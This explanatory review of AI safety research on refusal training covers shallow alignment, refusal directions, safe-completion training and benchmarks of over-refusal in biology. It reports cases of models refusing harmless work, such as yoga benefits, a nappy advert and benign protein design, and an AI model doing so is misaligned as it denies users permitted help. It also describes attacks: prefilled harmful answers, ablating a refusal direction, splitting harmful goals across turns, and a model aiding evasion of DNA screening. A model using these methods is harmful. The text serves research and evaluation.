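Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training changes a prediction very little when the model is already confident in it, and a base model can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well once it has the opening. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the influence of training on that prediction is at most proportional to √(2ε). The limit at a probability of 98% is a fifth of the limit at 50%. The probabilities they measured in real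 models were only around 50%, where the limit rules out very little, so the proof describes an idealised version of the effect. The proof also covers only two simpler training methods, not RLHF with a reward model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF also gives early tokens the strongest training signal.

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the protection by training Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer was a normal refusal. The rest of the time, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its original answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each kind of attack succeeded.

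| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already begun, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful answer already begun, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to how the model samples its words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. It won 49.5% of comparisons against a reference model, down from 51.8%. But computer-optimised attacks still worked nearly one time in five, and further training on harmful examples could undo the refusals.

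Newer training methods have also affected later parts of answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and reports that its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models and finds that they differ from the base model throughout responses to harmful requests, but only slightly on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it replies, and shifts most of the change from training to that assessment.

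Shallow protection is therefore a common but avoidable result of training. Deeper protection may not be enough, though. Lyu and colleagues point out that a model tends to continue what it has started at any point in an answer, even after a long and proper refusal. They recommend training models to recover from harmful text wherever it appears, and their first attempt at this improved resistance.

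Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they don't have to decide whether to refuse in the first few words of the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open-weight reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five separate chains of reasoning per request and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains did, so the reasoning was affecting the decision.

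They then examined 32 requests per model for which the reasoning clearly decided the outcome. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. Of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. The decision was still shallow, but it now happened at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason over its safety policies, the decision formed more gradually. This fits the idea that safety training can make a model actually use its reasoning to decide, although the two models differ in many other ways.

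### Recognising harm without refusing

A model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers. A direction is a particular pattern of change across these numbers, and some directions correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction on which refusal depended. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

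The models kept nearly all their other abilities when they lost their refusals. Safety training had evidently left the harmful knowledge in place and added a fairly separate mechanism for withholding it. The method matters most for open-weight models, because users of a hosted chatbot cannot alter its internal state. But Arditi and colleagues also found early evidence that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal through wording alone.

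Part of the refusal mechanism may exist before safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. In two of the three pairs, refusal depended on the same direction in both models, so later training seemed to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

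It is unclear whether these models were really untuned. Two, from Alibaba and Google, came out after ChatGPT, and their pretraining data may have included chatbot refusals, filtered text or artificial examples. The third, Meta's first LLaMA, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt and seemed to work differently inside the model. In a later check, Pythia, a base model with publicly documented training data, refused only 13% of harmful requests. Pretraining can produce some refusals, but the rate depends heavily on the data and on how researchers present the request.

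Developers could use this by putting more safety into pretraining, which Wei and colleagues suggested to reduce the conflict between goals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that this cut a base model's attack success rate from 44% to 11%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text, reports a fall from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% with a variant of the method. The two studies used different tests, so their starting rates are not comparable. Over-refusal remains a risk. *Beyond Safe Data* describes another model, SafeLM, that refused to design an advertisement for nappies because they are children's products.

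Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot do, and found a distinct direction for each, but strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. In the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, interfering with one direction made harmful answers more common, but less reliably than in older chat models. It also typically reduced the model's performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

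The more important revision separates recognising harm from refusing. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent the two separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that for 62 of 200 harmful requests, the model gave a harmful answer even though an internal danger signal was already present partway through its processing.

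Further training on harmless data can also make models refuse less often even though they still recognize harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 138 retrained models, of which 84 answered harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before. The researchers could still tell from the models' internal states whether a request was harmful. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models with poor safety training, the internal signal for refusal drops sharply at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Better-trained models showed little or no drop.

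These findings may explain why some chatbots helped with requests they could identify as misconduct. They also suggest that connecting the harm signal more firmly to refusal could help, and *HARC* (2026) proposes training that does this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the harm signal gets easier to read as a harmful answer continues, so a system could check for it partway through.

This evidence is limited because the model may not use a signal that researchers can read. The tests also relied mostly on openly harmful requests, which differ from harmless ones in many ways. A request to shorten a methods section by dropping an awkward detail, or a dual-use question about a virus, may produce a much less clear signal.

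### When a behaviour is rare but still possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training which only makes a behaviour less likely cannot protect a model from every possible prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. For a harmless example, imagine a model that writes letters as a polite correspondent nearly always and as a rude one once in a million times, so α is 0.000001. As the model reads the text so far, the weights shift towards whichever component was more likely to have produced it. The odds follow the usual rule for updating on evidence:

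$$\frac{\text{new weight of bad component}}{\text{new weight of good component}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

where s is the text so far. If s is much more typical of the rude correspondent, the model will probably continue rudely, however rare rudeness was at the start.

The theorem says how much text is enough. Let β be the least amount by which an average sentence from the bad component favours that component, measured as a logarithm. Each such sentence then multiplies the odds by about e raised to the power β. Let ε be how close the model's behaviour must come to a chosen level of badness. There is always a prompt that achieves this with a length, in sentences, of

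$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the one-in-a-million behaviour needs about 3.5 sentences, so four are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer raises the figure only to 4.9. The number of sentences grows with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity, so even huge reductions in how often a model misbehaves add very little protection.

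Other safeguards force an adversarial prompt to be longer but don't make it impossible. Instructions placed before the conversation lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their own length. The user needs more text in a conversation than in a single message, because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component. Picking the best of n answers adds only (ln n)/β sentences.

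The argument requires the bad component to have some weight, which is almost certainly true of deployed models, since RLHF with a drift penalty lowers the probability of an answer without making it zero. It also depends on two much stronger assumptions, that the bad component stays distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer and that it keeps behaving badly whatever the text says. A model's behaviour can always be formally divided into two parts, but nothing guarantees that either part will behave so consistently.

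Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, using behaviours such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. They could not extract the real components, so they trained separate models as substitutes. The chat model's behaviour shifted after about three sentences, close to the prediction. They also estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model as in its base model, and conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. Expressing an unpleasant opinion is much easier than giving correct help with a difficult experiment, and a jailbreak does not supply expertise that a model lacks.

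More recent work loosely supports the mixture idea. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps a range of characters that models can adopt and measures how far a model has moved from its default role as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 drifted from that role and began giving a distressed user harmful replies. Limiting the drift inside the model while it ran made the replies less harmful. The theorem does not rule out this kind of protection, because it assumes that only the text influences a finished model. Wolf and colleagues recommended methods that control a model while it runs.

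The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find one before the developer notices. It also leaves out the classifiers and account monitoring that a deployed system has. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful prompts and answers also faces serious computational barriers. Estimating how much effort an attack on a particular product would take requires testing, because neither result covers it.

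### What human raters can't judge

RLHF can also fail because the people who compare answers don't know which one is safer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better practice could address, such as careless mistakes, from problems that would require a different method. The second group includes the fact that people can't judge difficult work well, even with perfect information and plenty of time. The paper cites an experiment in which raters had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

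This problem is worse in specialist science. Most contractors can see what is wrong with inventing forty measurements, but far fewer can tell whether excluding six patients from an analysis is legitimate, or whether a detail in an answer about virology is common knowledge or the missing piece of a dangerous project. Their mistakes can push training towards answers whose dangers they don't notice and away from harmless answers that sound alarming.

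Pairwise comparison can train a reward model to prefer a dangerous answer even when many raters recognize the danger. Suppose 40% of raters notice that the more detailed of two answers is dangerous and choose the other one, while 60% choose the detailed answer because it looks more helpful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will learn to score the dangerous answer about 0.4 points higher. The comparisons don't record that the minority saw a serious danger and the majority saw only a small gain in detail. Casper and colleagues make the same general point that comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

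Raters can also be misled, and the reward model learns what they approve of, so RLHF can reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. A rater who doesn't know the statistics might give a high score to a fluent justification for dropping inconvenient data.

Written policies and model judges leave fewer decisions to contractors, but someone still has to write the policy and check the judge. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreement over safety labels to mistakes, unclear policies and differences in values, with examples from language models acting as raters. Clearer rules address only the unclear policies, and replacing people with models does not remove mistakes or differences in values.

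Experts could rate the answers instead, but they are expensive. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, three doctoral candidates in the relevant field independently judged each of 173 requests and answers, following a five-step procedure. Having three experts judge each of the 33,000 requests used for InstructGPT's reward model would take 99,000 judgements, even with only one answer per request. Biosecurity specialists also differ substantially over how large a risk AI poses and what to do about it, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so two of them could agree that an answer is accurate and still disagree about whether a model should give it.

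## Training models to give safe answers instead of refusing

A model that can only comply or refuse can't give limited detail on a dangerous subject, though experts may disagree about how much it should give. In August 2025, OpenAI published safe-completion training, a method Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5 that adds options between complying and refusing. It rewards a model for giving an answer that is both safe and useful, while refusal training rewards it for correctly deciding whether to refuse a request.

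Yuan and colleagues' main example is a technical question about lighting fireworks from a distance, which could come from someone preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. They gave two versions of the question to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with refusal training. Both asked for the same information, but one read like an engineering problem and the other sounded a little more suspicious. The model answered the engineering version in full, with specific figures, and flatly refused the other. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

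SciIntBench found the same weakness with research misconduct, where rewording a request often turned a refusal into help. Rewording can make the user seem more innocent, but it doesn't make dangerous instructions any safer, so it should work less well against a model trained to judge its own answer.

### A different definition of harm

OpenAI had to change its rules as well as its training. Its earlier policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse any request for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or any request that came too close to this. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it gives "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas can all count. For example, a model may broadly describe how car thieves commonly work, but must not give instructions that someone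 could follow.

The model should still consider a user's stated intent. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give them even general information that it would give to anyone else.

### The two stages of training

The first stage follows deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3. A model learns from example answers written with access to the safety policy. Another model, which can see the policy, filters out unsafe answers.

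The older method's instructions required the model to either comply or refuse. The new instructions give it three options. If the request is harmless, it can answer directly. If the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it can give general guidance and leave out operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests something else. In one training example, a user asks about paying for chewing gum and walking out of the shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

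The second stage is reinforcement learning, and this is where most of the change lies. The model writes several answers to a request, and two reward models score each one from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score, h, can be high for either of two reasons. The answer may do what the user asked, or it may serve the user's wider interests by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward for answer i is the product of the two scores:

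$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Suppose a user asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, and the policy allows general information but forbids detailed troubleshooting. The scores in this table are made up.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h · s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| High-level answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
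| Detailed harmful answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The high-level answer receives the highest reward, so training makes similar answers more common. Refusal training would never have reinforced it, because the correct response was always either full help or a refusal.

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. If it added them, the flat refusal would get 1.1 and the detailed harmful answer 1.0, so training would barely distinguish between them.

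Helpfulness can still make up for a minor violation. Suppose a fifth answer contains slightly too much detail and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Its reward is 0.63, higher than the fully compliant high-level answer's. The formula is therefore less strict than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy. A hard cut-off, with no reward for any violation, would be stricter, but a model would then get the same reward for a slightly unsafe answer as for a complete set of dangerous instructions, so it would not learn which was worse.

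### Comparing the two kinds of training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair were experimental models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. The second pair were released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5). Because the products also differed in design, data and general ability, the experimental pair gives better evidence about the training method itself.

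The main test used about 9,000 anonymised requests from ChatGPT users. About two thirds concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A reasoning model classified the requests by apparent intent as benign, dual-use or malicious. Each model being tested answered every request four times. Automated graders marked each answer safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

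In the experimental pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer, while safety stayed about the same for benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point for malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 for every kind of request, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

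The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests comes mostly from the rating scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and a concrete, appropriate alternative can score 3. The new training rewards models for offering education and alternatives, so a higher score was to be expected. The gain reflects more constructive refusals, which may be of little use to someone who wanted only the dangerous part of the answer.

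Yuan and colleagues also had people compare the models' answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer.

| Human judgement | Experimental, refusal | Experimental, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
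| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

### Less serious failures

The researchers also had a model rate how harmful each unsafe answer was, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The safe-completion models' unsafe answers were typically less harmful. In the human review, the share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model in the experimental pair and half as high in the production pair.

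The reward formula may help explain this, because an answer with slightly too much detail can still receive some reward, while a severe violation receives none. It may also explain one contrary result in the experimental pair, where safe-completion training made answers slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

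A separate test used 620 requests related to biological risk, some of which only sounded dangerous. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its overall rate of moderately or highly harmful answers was less than 35% of o3's.

Safe-completion training can't be credited with all of that improvement. On the same biology requests, the two experimental models were about equally safe, and the new training raised only helpfulness, by roughly half a point. GPT-5's better safety score could therefore come from its other advantages over o3. Another possibility, suggested by Yuan and colleagues, is that more capable models are better at learning to give safe completions.

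All of these tests used requests drawn from ordinary ChatGPT use or chosen for their subject. They show how the models respond to those requests, but provide much less evidence of how the models respond to a skilled attacker who keeps trying.

### Relying on the grader

Safe-completion training depends on a grader that can recognize dangerous details. In the made-up example, suppose the safety grader sometimes misses the danger in the detailed answer and gives it a 1 instead of a 0. The detailed answer will earn more on average than a flat refusal if the grader misses the danger more than 10% of the time, and more than the high-level answer if it does so more than 60% of the time. A grader's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If it can't detect that a certain laboratory detail is dangerous, it will probably miss that detail every time, and training will then teach the model to include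 it.

The tests might not reveal such a mistake, because they also relied on automated graders, which could have the same gaps in knowledge. The human review is a partial check, but Yuan and colleagues chose reviewers with a strong record on "knowledge-worker tasks", who might not spot the crucial detail in an answer about virology.

A grader can also be too cautious. If it treats harmless technical detail as dangerous, the model learns to give biologists general overviews of what they already know. These answers may be no more useful than a refusal, and the problem is harder to notice because the model appears to have answered.

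Both reward models read the user's request as well as the answer, so a convincing cover story might still affect the scores. Judging the answer is useful despite this, because a grader can look for dangerous content whatever the user's story is.

Training models to give safe answers works less well for research misconduct than for dangerous biology. A detailed protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous is risky whoever has it, but a table of forty invented measurements could be test data or fraud, and a grader can't tell which from the table alone. Labelling the data as simulated would suit an honest statistician but wouldn't stop a student from passing it off as real. The training probably helps more when it teaches the model to suggest an honest alternative, such as writing up the experiment that failed.

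### When partial answers add up

Answers that are safe individually can also be harmful together. A book-club chatbot that must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel might tell a reader which characters had a key to the house and, on another occasion, which ones lied about the time. Neither answer identifies the murderer, but a reader who has both may be able to work it out. Similarly, each answer about a dangerous experiment could get a safety score of 1, even though a grader who saw all the answers together would give them a 0.

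Safe completions give away a little information each time, which a user could combine across many answers, whereas flat refusals give the user nothing to combine. The risk depends on how general the answers are. Ten overviews of virology probably repeat one another and still don't amount to a working protocol. The greater risk comes from answers specific enough to fill a gap but not specific enough to break the rules. In arguing for layered safeguards, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help, which is the situation in which such answers could accumulate.

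Yuan and colleagues recognise that attackers often start with a legitimate-sounding purpose and gradually move from general discussion to specifics, so they use a reward that discourages actionable detail in proportion to the risk. This should help when one reply goes too far, but not when every reply stays just within the limit. *A Safety Report*, which covers GPT-5.2 and several competing models, provides some evidence that this is a practical problem. It found that models often resisted fixed jailbreak templates but were highly vulnerable to attacks that split a harmful goal into parts over a conversation.

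Part of OpenAI's response is "safety context", which the GPT-6 Astra system card describes as a safeguard outside the model that combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI tested Astra, with and without this safeguard, on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed the danger. Astra did significantly better than earlier models. In a separate account of its protections against cyberattacks, OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. The self-harm and violence results may not carry over to biology, because recognising that someone is becoming violent is different from recognising that six laboratory questions belong to one dangerous project. A company also cannot easily connect questions that someone spreads across several accounts or several companies' chatbots.

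In a more recent test, partial help was the wrong response. SecureBio, which evaluates the biological risks of AI, tested early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In one test, it asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused all of them. In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion.

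This made the immediate answer less dangerous, but SecureBio warned that the user might be able to apply the same help to something harmful. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers. Versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout. SecureBio did not trace the behaviour to safe-completion training, but the case shows that models should refuse some requests, because removing the dangerous material from an answer isn't enough when the method itself is dangerous.

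A refusal can still be informative. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which builds on the idea of safe completions, steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it should refuse. Honest users still get some of the benefit, and the model doesn't give partial help on the forbidden task.

### Safe completions in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI still uses safe completions and now reports a "safe completion rate" for its models, which is the share of cases in which a model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. Even a flat refusal of a harmful request can count as a safe completion, so the rate is useful only alongside a measure of over-refusal.

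When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in responding safely to harmful requests and being helpful on legitimate ones, meaning that it was better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgemental warnings. Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across OpenAI's safety evaluations.

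OpenAI built its main benchmark from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and ran it without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the deployed model. The scores therefore measure how Astra itself behaves on hard cases, not how often it fails in ordinary use. We also can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from safe-completion training, because Astra differs from its predecessors in many other ways, including additional training against jailbreaks.

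OpenAI has also gone back to considering the user when deciding how its model should answer. Astra can be stricter with flagged users, so two people who ask the same dual-use question may get different answers. If the flag reflects a pattern of behaviour, this is more reliable than guessing intent from one carefully worded message. But a legitimate researcher whose work looks suspicious could also be flagged and lose help that the model gives to unflagged users.

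## How models respond to legitimate biology research

Models can also refuse to help biologists who have done nothing suspicious if what they study resembles something dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 19 models the same protein-design tasks and changing only how dangerous the target protein was.

### One task, three targets

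RefusalBench has 141 requests in 47 sets of three. The requests in each set are for the same kind of work on three different proteins. The benign request is about a human protein with no known biosecurity concern. The borderline request is about a protein from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use request is about a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Because the task stays the same, differences in refusal within a set should come from the protein.

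Many of the dual-use requests could still come from legitimate scientists. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might become an antidote.

In May 2026, each model answered every request five times. Three language models acted as judges and rated each answer on a five-level scale, and the majority rating became the final one. The judges came from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, which had no models in the main test. The researchers used different judges for an NVIDIA model they added later. All three judges disagreed with one another on only 2% of answers, almost always about the type of refusal. The strict refusal rate counts answers that decline or deflect the task, but not those that give partial help.

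The researchers also wrote 15 requests with the stated aim of making something more harmful, which any well-trained model should refuse. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time. Three others, including Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3, each refused only once in 75 attempts.

All five researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company in this field, so they may have a commercial interest in models that refuse less. But they fixed their analysis plan before running the models, and they published their code and the 141 main requests so others can check the results.

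### How often the models refused

The rate of strict refusal on identical requests ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The table gives the rates for seven of the 19 models, along with Youden's J, which measures how well a model's refusals track risk.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
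| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Thirteen models refused at most 6% of benign requests, but three refused more than half.

A model's developer was a strong predictor of refusal. After adjusting for the task and risk class, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The odds are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of no refusal, so if other models refused a request 10% of the time, a Claude model would refuse it about 70% of the time. The test included only four Claude models, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 6 to 78. The developer's country had no detectable effect, though the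 test was too small to rule out a moderate one.

When the target was benign, Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think the rates differ because Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the output to cause harm.

Kimi's place at the top of RefusalBench is doubtful. For *BioTIER*, a SecureBio test, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they should answer. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the first group and answered about 98% or more of the second. The two tests asked for different kinds of help, which may explain some of the difference in results. A filter or fault in the service the RefusalBench team used to access Kimi could also have blocked its answers.

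BioTIER found much less over-refusal in general. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions. The main exceptions were Claude models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. The questions they refused were mostly harmless ones about risky subjects. SecureBio works to prevent biological threats, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate over-refusal.

RefusalBench also found that nine of 18 frontier models (excluding Llama) refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and gave partial help with at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help with 64%. About a third of the nine models' partial answers to these requests mentioned safety or possible misuse. Some may have been good safe completions, and others dangerous instructions with a disclaimer. The researchers did not assess how useful the answers would be to someone planning harm.

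### Measuring whether refusals track risk

A model with a high refusal rate may be good at recognising danger, or it may just refuse almost everything. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, separates the two:

$$J = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{dual-use}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign})$$

A model that refuses 96 of 100 dual-use requests and 94 of 100 benign ones stops nearly all of the risky requests, but its J is 0.96 − 0.94, or 0.02. A perfect score is 1. A model that never refuses scores 0, and one that refuses at random scores 0 on average, regardless of how often it refuses. A model that refuses 80 of the dual-use requests and 5 of the benign ones scores 0.75, even though it lets more risky requests through than the first model.

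Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 0.234, about 65% lower than that of the two previous versions. All three versions refused every dual-use request, so the drop came from refusals of benign requests, which rose from about 33% to 77%.

Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration rather than a safety improvement. That may be too strong, because their test, RefusalBench, contained no jailbreaks or other attempts to disguise a request. A developer might accept more false alarms to catch disguised requests, and RefusalBench can't show whether Opus 4.7 catches more of them.

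Youden's J also counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even when the work could lead to an antidote. The researchers therefore calculated a second version, which replaces the dual-use requests with the 15 openly harmful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922 because it refused nearly all of the openly harmful requests but helped at least partly with most of the dual-use ones. Gemini is therefore either badly or very well calibrated, depending on whether it should have helped with the dual-use work. Grok still comes first, with 0.970, and Opus 4.7 stays at 0.234.

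### Refusals by the model and blocks by the system

A user may get no help because the model itself refuses the request, or because a safety classifier or other filter blocks it, either by stopping the request before the model answers or by withholding the answer afterwards. Only the model's own refusal results from refusal training.

Weidener and colleagues attribute Claude's high refusal rates to Anthropic's access path, which includes the model and any filters around it, rather than to the model's weights alone. One reason they give is that 99.8% of Claude's refusals were labeled "safety policy", but the researchers automatically gave that label to answers marked as filtered, which weakens this evidence. The filter marks themselves are more informative, and every Claude refusal of the 15 openly harmful requests had one.

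The researchers also tested five models with four other sets of standing instructions, using 36 of the requests. When told to refuse if in doubt, Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing almost no requests to refusing 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the benign requests, the same as before. If the model itself were deciding what to refuse, it would probably have become more cautious, whereas an outside filter might be unaffected by the instruction.

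Sonnet did react to one change, refusing 61.7% of the benign requests when the instructions described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work. A small 2025 experiment, *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, found a similar effect in two older models on a harmless rewriting task. Mentioning a legitimate purpose can evidently increase refusals, perhaps because it resembles a cover story.

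In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider's filter. They gave AI agents, which can use tools and work through several steps, 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of attempts at the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. That 4% is about 7% of the attempts that got past the filter.

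Researchers can therefore learn little about RLHF from a refusal rate measured from outside, because when a filter blocks a request first, they can't tell whether the model would have refused it. GPT-5.5 might have answered all of the blocked tasks or none of them. To explain Opus 4.7's fall, Weidener and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback can make a model too cautious in ambiguous cases, but by their own argument a stricter filter could equally be the cause.

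Filters can also change without a new model. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for hazardous questions had risen by 28 percentage points, and the share of its refusals that came from Google's filter had gone from zero to almost 100%. GPT-5.5's refusal rate for hazardous questions had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Grok's lead in RefusalBench was measured in May 2026 and may therefore not have lasted.

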